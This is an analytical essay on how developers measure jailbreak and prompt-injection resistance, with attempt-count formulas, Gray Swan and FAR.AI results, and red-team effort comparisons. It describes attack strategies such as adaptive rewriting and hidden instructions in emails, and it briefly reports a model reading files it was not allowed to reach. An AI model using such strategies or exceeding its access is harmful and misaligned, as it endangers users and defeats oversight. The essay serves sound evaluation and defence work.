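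The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. The same 40 successes could have come from four requests on which every attempt worked. The average would still be 96%, and so would the worst-case rate, even at ten attempts. A model that always fails on four requests is easier to repair than one that occasionally fails on 18.

If the curve drops steeply and then flattens, attackers either find a way through quickly or don't find one, so the results for a budget of five would give a reader most of the information. If the curve keeps falling, persistent attackers are still finding ways through, and a larger budget would probably have produced a worse score.

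Astra's curve lies above those of earlier models, which means that it withstood these attackers better. It remains well short of 100%, however.

In the adaptive test, the attacker responds to whichever model it is facing, so an older model doesn't have to answer a list of prompts selected for its own weaknesses, as it does in the static test. But the score also depends on the attacker, and a model can do well because the attacker is poor. Results for older models help to check this. If the same attacker regularly jailbreaks GPT-5.6 Sol and has more trouble with Astra, the attacker is at least competent and Astra is probably harder to jailbreak. If it rarely jailbreaks either, the test provides little evidence about Astra.

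The budget is only a rough guide to how many tries a real attacker would have. Because OpenAI sets a stricter refusal boundary for flagged users, someone who makes fifty attempts from one account may face a more cautious model by the end. But attackers can open new accounts and share what they learn, and together they may make far more attempts than any developer's test allows.

### What a held-out attacker can show

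A held-out attacker, which OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, wrote half the prompts in each of Astra's static tests. OpenAI's older tests were weaker in this respect. For GPT-5.2, it measured resistance to prompt injection with attacks from the same pool of data it had used in training, and warned that the results didn't represent the model's ability to handle new attacks.

A score that pools the familiar and unfamiliar halves can still hide a difference between them. If OpenAI built its cyber evaluations the same way, half from each source, Astra's 91.5% could mean 91.5% on both halves, or 100% on the familiar half and 83% on the unfamiliar half, the lowest unfamiliar score the total allows. In the second case, Astra would fail on 17% of the unfamiliar attacks, twice its overall failure rate of 8.5%.

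The gap between the two halves is therefore more informative than their average. A small gap suggests that the training also works against attackers that weren't used in it. A large gap suggests that the model has mostly learned to recognise the attacker it was trained against. However, the gap may also reflect a difference in the attackers' skill. Running an older model on both halves would help to separate the two explanations, provided that OpenAI hadn't trained that model against either attacker. If the older model also did much worse on the held-out half, those prompts are probably harder.

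It also matters how different the held-out attacker is from those used in training. Two attacker models from one company may share most of their training and try similar ways of deceiving a chatbot. In the adaptive test, OpenAI used held-out attackers that it describes as "quite different from the attackers used for training". It calls Astra's improvement against them promising evidence that the robustness generalises. That seems right, and the evidence is better than the static scores, since familiarity with the training attacks is a less likely explanation. But OpenAI both built the attackers and judged how different they were. The test goes some way beyond the training data, but readers have no measure of how far.

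An attacker also stops being held out once a developer trains the next model on the attacks that worked, because those attacks are no longer new to it. A milder version of this happens if the developer compares several snapshots of a model on the held-out test and releases the one with the best score. No attack has entered the training data, but the developer has still chosen the model partly for its performance against that attacker.

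### Defences that did well until the attacker adapted

Research outside the model cards suggests that static and adaptive tests can give widely different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025) examines 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of them had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their designers had usually tested them against a fixed set of attacks, or against automated attackers that were weak or not tailored to the defence.

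Nasr and colleagues used considerable computing power to attack each of the 12 defences with methods adjusted to its design. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who beat every defence they were set against.

The original near-zero results may have been accurate for attackers who didn't know about the defences or didn't try hard to get round them. Such a figure can mislead a reader who takes it as a forecast of what a motivated attacker will achieve, because the two can differ by 90 percentage points.

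These numbers don't apply to Astra or any other current model. Many of the defences were research prototypes, and some of the attackers had more access or computing power than an ordinary chatbot user. Commercial developers also combine several safeguards and can change them when they discover an attack, whereas the defences in the study were fixed. A motivated attacker would probably succeed less than 90% of the time against a well-defended product.

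The study is still relevant to interpreting a static score. A model that refuses 99% of a fixed list might withstand adaptive attackers nearly as well or hardly at all, and the score doesn't show which. Testing of frontier models since then has found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role play now almost never work on the best models. Most jailbreaks that still succeed come from attackers that rewrite their prompts after a refusal, often within one or two rewrites.

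If that holds generally, static scores will keep rising towards 100% while adaptive scores improve more slowly. OpenAI's results for Astra fit this pattern: the model refuses at a high rate on the fixed set but still falls short when the attacker gets many tries. Publishing only the static results would make the model look much more resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

### When resistance declines

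Jailbreak resistance can fall from one release to the next, even when a company is working hard to improve it. It fell with GPT-5.2 Instant, and another decline led OpenAI to adjust the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the successors to the GPT-6 models.

A regression like this is the reason to keep rerunning old attacks, as OpenAI did before Astra's release. A bad result is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but a good result is only weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks, because the developer has already had the chance to fix the old ones.

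Lowering a model's threshold for refusal and making it harder to deceive can both stop a jailbreak, but they affect legitimate users differently. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model rates the danger of each request from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 6. It rates a plain request for help with a weapon 9, but a good jailbreak disguises the request so that the model rates it 5 and answers. If the developer lowers the threshold to 4, the model will refuse the disguised request, but it will also refuse a vaccine researcher whose legitimate question rates 5. If the developer instead trains the model to recognize the disguise, the model will rate the disguised request 9 and refuse it. The threshold can then stay at 6, so the researcher still gets an answer.

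Either repair would raise the jailbreak score, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one the developer used. To judge the change to the GPT-6.2 models, they would need the models' jailbreak scores before and after it, GPT-6 Astra's score on the same attacks, and the over-refusal rate in the affected areas.

thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the regression plainly, but describes it as only partly mitigated. Discussing other tests of the same models, he says that he would like more curiosity about why scores fall. The cause matters for jailbreaks as well. If resistance fell because of a mistake in training, the developer can correct the mistake. If it fell because newer models are better at following elaborate instructions, including the elaborate instructions in a jailbreak, the problem may come back with each new release.

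## How do prompt-injection scores change when the attacker may try again?

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority, such as a shop's rule that its chatbot must not promise refunds. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, and the user is the victim. For example, if someone asks an agent to summarise their email, one message might contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

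With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped reporting direct injections to concentrate on attacks in which a third party hijacks the user's request. OpenAI still reports both direct and indirect injections. In its internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for the previous generation, with few failures against direct attacks and more when the attack came through tools or outside content. An agent can't simply ignore outside content, because its task usually requires reading it.

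### Why the setting matters

Developers often report indirect attacks separately for each setting. A coding agent reads files and runs commands. A browser agent reads web pages, including the advertisements. In computer use, the model looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, while in tool use it calls functions such as "send email" or "pay invoice". The attacker can hide text in different places and attempt different kinds of damage in each setting.

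When an attacker may try again, success rates can differ greatly between environments. In its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker never succeeded in coding environments, even with 200 attempts at each goal. In computer use, a similar attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, each consisting of one task, one planted attack and one harmful action that the attacker wants. The coding result is therefore not evidence of how safely the model will operate someone's desktop.

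The two tests also used different scenarios, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. A public competition offers a somewhat more even comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded on 4.8% of attempts in tool use, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. The order varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did worse in computer use than in tool use, so a buyer can't assume that an industry average ranks the settings correctly for one product.

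### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent of each other. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p and withstands k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model resists 99% of prompt injections and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 87% within 200.

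Developers have published enough results to test the formula. The table below gives results for Opus 4.6 in computer use, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, and for three models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Anthropic published the Gray Swan results in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | Reported success, one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
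|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every case. For Opus 4.6, it predicts 79% after eight attempts, a level the real attacker reached only by the 200th. Rounding doesn't explain the smaller gap for Opus 5. If the true one-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would still predict 2.2%.

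### Some scenarios fall early and others hold

The formula goes wrong mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and the attack works half the time in two and never in the other eight. The average success rate for one attempt is 10%, from which the formula predicts 88% after 20 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the two weak scenarios within a few tries and will never break the other eight, so the true figure is 20%.

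If p_i is the chance of success in scenario i, the correct calculation is

average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

If attempts within a scenario are independent, an attacker's average chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average success rate for a single attempt across scenarios. For more than one attempt, the chance is below this limit unless every scenario is equally hard.

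The Opus 4.6 result fits this explanation. Its 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later card describes 14 test cases for computer use. The attacker apparently succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed 200 times in a row in each of the other three. If every attempt had the average 17.8% chance of success, 200 straight failures would be practically impossible.

Opus 5 is a more extreme case. In the same setting, again with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the attacker's 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in one scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios did.

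As with jailbreaks, an average over attempts does not show how the failures are spread across scenarios. In coding, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, almost the same rate as in computer use. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios (33%), compared with 7% of computer-use scenarios.

The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken can move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested its models with probes, which inspect material from tools for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. When probes were added in coding tests of Claude Mythos 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios broken rose from eight to 11. Chance may explain both changes, but a developer that reported only one measure could show either an improvement or a decline, depending on which it chose.

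### When attackers learn

Attempts aren't independent, because adaptive attackers learn from earlier ones. If the chance of success rises from 1% on the first attempt to 10% on the fiftieth, a formula that assumes 1% for every attempt will underestimate the chance that at least one of the fifty succeeds.

Learning and uneven difficulty therefore push the result in opposite directions. In the table above, uneven difficulty had the larger effect. Learning can't have played much part on the Gray Swan benchmark, because it uses a fixed set of attacks that people had already written. The computer-use test does include learning, because it uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks in response to the model.

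The share of attempts that succeed reflects what the attacker learned from earlier attempts. A "one-attempt" figure calculated from thousands of attempts by an experienced attacker therefore isn't the chance that a beginner's first try will work. The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 is probably an average over many such attempts, since one try at each of 14 scenarios can't produce that number.

Dziemian and colleagues offer the best evidence on what happens when attackers keep trying. They counted successful attacks on each model as attempts accumulated and found that the totals grew roughly in a straight line. Attackers kept succeeding after the easy attacks were found, and on most models their success rate didn't suddenly jump. The exceptions included Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, where successes rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios with small changes.

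The straight line here is consistent with the flattening in the earlier examples because the two count different things. If an attacker breaks the same scenario 30 times with different wording, the total number of successes rises by 30 but the number of broken scenarios rises by one. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, more than a third, although only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, the best result in the competition. The 0.5% figure alone makes the model sound nearly immune.

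Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks against the same models, and many failed the second time. For the more robust model families, at least half of the reruns worked. An attacker may therefore succeed by resending an attack that failed. If an attack works half the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 75% with two attempts and 87.5% with three. The researchers usually scored each attack once per model because of the volume of attacks, and they warn that a single run may be unreliable.

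### Which average fits which attacker

A criminal who wants one particular finance director's agent to pay a false invoice can send many emails and needs only one to work. For the director, the more relevant figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds, provided that her work resembles those scenarios.

Other attackers put one instruction on a public web page that thousands of agents may read. They make one attempt per agent, so the success rate averaged over attempts is more informative. At a success rate of 0.2%, an instruction that 100,000 agents read would take control of 200 of them on average. That average holds even if the agents tend to fail together, but the page might then control far more than 200 agents or none.

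Real attackers may be weaker than the ones in these tests. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target system and risks detection with every try. In the competition, participants could see the conversation before the planted text and knew the exact action to aim for, but they could not build up an attack over several turns of a conversation with the agent. The results are therefore an upper estimate only for attacks that have one chance to work.

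### How Astra can score 99.79% and still fail

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much measured resistance to indirect prompt injection depends on the test. In the company's internal evaluation with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, Astra's success rate in resisting injections, averaged over every query to the model, was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. In Gray Swan's evaluation, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who saw only the internal score would think the problem was nearly solved.

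Gray Swan allowed more attempts before scoring, which explains part of the difference. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would become about 3.1% over 15 independent attempts. That is still well below 8.5%, so Gray Swan's attacks must also have worked better. For at least one of 15 independent attempts to succeed 8.5% of the time, each attempt would need a success rate of about 0.59%, nearly three times the failure rate in OpenAI's test. If the scenarios differ in difficulty, the average success rate per attempt must be higher than 0.59%.

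The attacks in the two tests came from different sources. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so these may be more familiar to Astra. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,810 attacks selected from those people made in its competitions. The scores can't be used to separate the effect of familiarity from that of attack quality.

The choice of attacks can change a score more than the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate in Anthropic's original computer-use test. An older model, Opus 4.5, had already reached 0%, so Anthropic and Gray Swan brought in a stronger version of the attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded against each model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Only the attacker had changed, so the original 0% depended on the attacks used in the test.

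Selecting attacks that have already worked has a similar effect. In the competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues tested it on 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded. For Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against other models, but none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore be easy for strong ones.

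### Gray Swan scores in two companies' cards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from different versions of the Gray Swan benchmark. The results in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 are based on 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, covering 28 scenarios. Those in OpenAI's card for Astra are based on 1,810 attacks from that quarter and from April. The attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

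Sol's two results differ by seven points, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't establish that Astra is four times as vulnerable. OpenAI's set of attacks may have been harder, which would make Astra look worse. But OpenAI reports the result for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. Anthropic tested competitors through their public interfaces, which may have had safeguards of their own. Multiplying one score by the ratio of Sol's two results wouldn't correct for these differences, because a harder set of attacks needn't affect every model equally.

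The comparison within Anthropic's card is better because all the models faced the same 1,130 attacks. Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. They had tailored some of the attacks to it and none to Opus 5.

Scores also changed on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used before this one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 later gave a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts without extended thinking. By then Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected errors in the grading, and the results excluded direct injections. These changes, which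 did not make Opus 4.5 safer, may explain most of the difference.

### Zero per cent, with auto mode on

Scores also depend on whether safeguards are on. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded on 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that second result, although the article explains that it applies only with auto mode on.

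The attacker had ten attempts per scenario. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. It published results for no safeguards and for auto mode, but not for the probes alone, which is a common case. The attack success rate for a Cowork user who hasn't turned on auto mode therefore falls somewhere between the two published rates.

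Repeated attempts can also reduce a safeguard's benefit. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attacker's success rate by almost half on one attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but by only about a quarter over 200 attempts, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The safeguards still protected three more scenarios over 200 attempts, but someone relying on the one-attempt result would overestimate the benefit to a user facing a persistent attacker.

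### Beyond the last attempt

A curve that stops at 15 attempts doesn't show what happens at 16 or 200. For example, either of the following patterns across 28 scenarios would round to Opus 5's published Gray Swan scores. In both, the model is much easier to attack in one scenario than in the other 27.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt in the weak scenario | 5.3% | 4% |
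| Success per attempt in each of the others | 0% | 0.025% |
| Average success, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Average success within 200 attempts | 3.6% | 8.3% |

In pattern A, more attempts don't help the attacker once an attack has succeeded in the weak scenario. In pattern B, the attacker is still slowly succeeding in more of the remaining scenarios after 200 attempts. Separate results for each scenario would help distinguish the two patterns.

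Developers have become more open about repeated attempts, though not steadily. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that Anthropic published results by setting and for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 did neither. A later VentureBeat comparison still listed a single score for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's chart for Astra improves on this by giving results at one, ten and 15 attempts. Anthropic had good reason to replace its earlier Gray Swan benchmark, because its models were close to the maximum score, but the new benchmark stops at 15 attempts, while the old one went up to 100.

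The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the time or money an attack takes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, or 500 at a rate of 0.2%. In pattern A, an attacker who had found the weak scenario would need only about 19. Five hundred automated attempts might take little time or money, while 500 carefully written emails from a human expert could take weeks. Neither company's injection scores include the time or money required for an attempt, or the chance that someone notices the attack and blocks it.

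Injection scores, like safe response rates, count every failure by the model equally. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker tries to get an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, and in others, to plant a security hole in a company's software. Most scenarios also required the agent to hide what it had done from the user, so an attack that caused the damage but left a visible clue counted as a failed attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate of 8.5%. A user who learns of a fraudulent payment from the agent's summary may be able to stop it, but can't recover a file if the agent has deleted the only copy.

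## What do human and outside red-teamers report that can be counted?

An attack success rate doesn't show how much work the attacks took. A 5% rate could come from a student working for an afternoon or from a team of specialists working for two weeks with custom software. Red-teamers can also report how many people took part, how long they spent, and what expertise and access they had. Other useful details are how serious the findings were, how long the first major jailbreak took or what it cost, and how many findings the developer has fixed.

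Developers publish these counts unevenly. OpenAI reported how many outside experts tested GPT-4. Its card for GPT-6 Astra describes a programme of internal and external testing to find and fix jailbreaks, and the card's chart for adaptive attackers measures effort in attempts. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives hours, days or attempts for most of the groups that tested Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

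### Eight tests of one set of safeguards

Anthropic wrote a series of offensive hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware, and chose ones that its older models could usually complete. So if Fable 5 didn't complete a task, the likely cause was a refusal or a block, not a lack of skill. Most testers worked from these tasks. Many of them attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable's, rather than Fable itself.

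| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs (contractor) | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
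| 10a Labs (contractor) | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE (contractor) | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part in any of these tests, and the units of effort can't be converted into one another. The public bounty's totals imply an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones, whereas Trajectory Labs spent days on a single attack.

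Testers also had different levels of access. Bounty participants couldn't use the programming interface (API), which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, so a weak attacker alone doesn't explain the 5% result against Fable. Anthropic attributes that 5% partly to simple tasks that also have legitimate uses.

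AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, made quick progress against Fable. But it warned that the time this took doesn't measure how robust Fable is relative to other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. When Anthropic released the model, AISI was still testing and had not reliably gotten Fable to complete long tasks.

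Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them, because AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but no tester reported a universal jailbreak before the release.

### What counts as universal

Red-teamers often look for universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for every request. But definitions vary. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, requires success on at least three-quarters of its test requests in a domain. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, one prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation.

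OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) each required answers to ten questions, compared with five in the 2026 challenge. If a prompt had an independent 75% chance of getting an answer to each question, it would get answers to all five about 24% of the time, but to all ten only about 6% of the time. Unless the five newer questions are much harder, the 2026 challenge is easier to win, so the number of winners wouldn't be comparable between the two years.

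The GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI announced in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that it was doubling the reward to $50,000 and turning the bounty into a continuing private programme that would also cover GPT-5.6. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, hours or successful jailbreaks, or report whether anyone has won the prize. Cyber Security News reported that the bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's coding products, so even a well-documented failure to jailbreak it there wouldn't show how well the model resists jailbreaks in ChatGPT.

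The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks became a political matter after Fable's release. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company removed access for everyone to comply. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak can't be reused as widely as a universal one, but it can still do serious harm if it works for the task an attacker cares about.

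### How much a failed search proves

"No universal jailbreak found" could describe twenty minutes of testing or a year of it. If testers need H hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and are equally likely to succeed in any hour, then

P(none found in T hours) = e^(−T/H)

When T is three times H, this probability is about 5%. A failed search of T hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only average search times shorter than T/3. For example, 20 hours without success rules out an average below about 7 hours, and 1,000 hours rules out one below about 330.

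The formula still overstates the value of large bounties because it treats every hour as equally useful. If an attack takes an expert 40 hours to develop, 500 people who each try for two hours may never find it, despite spending 1,000 hours in total. The longest individual effort and the testers' experience can matter more than the total hours.

One way around this is to have the same experts attack different models. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies gives times of ten minutes for one model and seven hours for the other, which are probably the basis for that figure. The ratio is more informative than either time alone, because the experts' skill affects both.

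AISI nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The effort required also depended on what the attacker wanted. Davies reports that jailbreaking took five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single "time to jailbreak" for a whole model would hide that gap, which probably reflects where developers have concentrated their defences. Davies also found that a model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks, explaining only about 10% of the variation between models.

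### What a jailbreak costs

Effort can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on model usage to find one universal jailbreak. The team, at FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, and adapted most of them from public sources. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, the team assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

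In July 2026 they ran these attacks against four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In each domain, they first tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on the domain's full set of 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54.

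| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is the amount the team spent testing the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

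That average counts minor variants of one jailbreak as separate finds. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak for one particular domain. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The estimate is higher when the working jailbreaks are near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer ways in than ten different tricks.

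This second estimate depends heavily on how the attacker is assumed to test candidates. Someone who tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms promising ones on about a hundred would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok in the four domains where the search succeeded. An attacker who skipped the first step and fully tested every candidate would spend between $719 and $954. Grok was still the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak under either assumption.

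The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the time needed to build it. An attacker without such tools might spend much more, while one who found a working jailbreak on a forum might spend almost nothing.

### Why $14,200 describes the search

An average cost per jailbreak can't be calculated when a search finds nothing, so the researchers calculated the highest success rate consistent with finding none. If 0.3% of the possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). They could therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, and they converted this limit into a minimum average cost of $14,200 per jailbreak.

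This figure is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search. Timm and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. Even if the true average were exactly $14,200, about 63% of searches would cost less, because a few very long searches pull the average up.

The same $14,200 limit applies to every combination of model and domain in which the search found nothing. This includes Grok 4.5 in biology and Fable 5 in all five domains. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. If FAR.AI ran more attacks without success, the limit would rise even though the models hadn't changed.

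The limit also applies only to attacks that combine techniques at random. Against Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. The expert used the same techniques, so choosing better combinations was enough to make a universal attack 12 times as likely against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini.

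The researchers chose to leave out adaptive attacks, which they note can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

In June, AISI needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. In July, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Fable 5, and none was universal in the cyber domain. The two teams used different methods and requests, AISI didn't report whether its jailbreak would have met FAR.AI's threshold, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards in between. Even so, FAR.AI's result doesn't show the minimum effort needed to get hacking help from Fable 5.

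**Could the grader have missed a universal jailbreak?** In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's automated grader missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may help explain why the search found no universal jailbreaks in biology even for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-guided attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. For the Claude and GPT models, the final human labels included no successful jailbreaks, so the check couldn't measure how often the grader would miss one.

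A model can also give harmful help without a universal jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refused over 90%. It correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. FAR.AI had chosen requests with little or no legitimate use, which are easier for models to recognise as harmful, and it tested the released product with its safeguards, whereas SecureBio tested before the release. The two results measure different things, and someone worried about biological misuse would want both.

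### Severity, repairs and secrecy

A count of successful attacks, like a safe response rate, should be reported with some measure of severity. Anthropic gives a rough measure for its public bounty, noting that both jailbreaks involved simpler tasks with some legitimate uses.

A severity rating is weaker evidence when the developer assigns it. An outside testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic reported the incident and rated it low severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for rating jailbreaks. A shared standard would make ratings easier to compare, but they would still depend on who applied it.

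The share of findings fixed doesn't show whether a developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported prompts. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch them, so they wrote new prompts using the same tricks. A developer could block ten known prompts and report all ten as fixed while its model remained vulnerable to the trick behind them.

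The time an attacker needs to get around a fix is a better measure. Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

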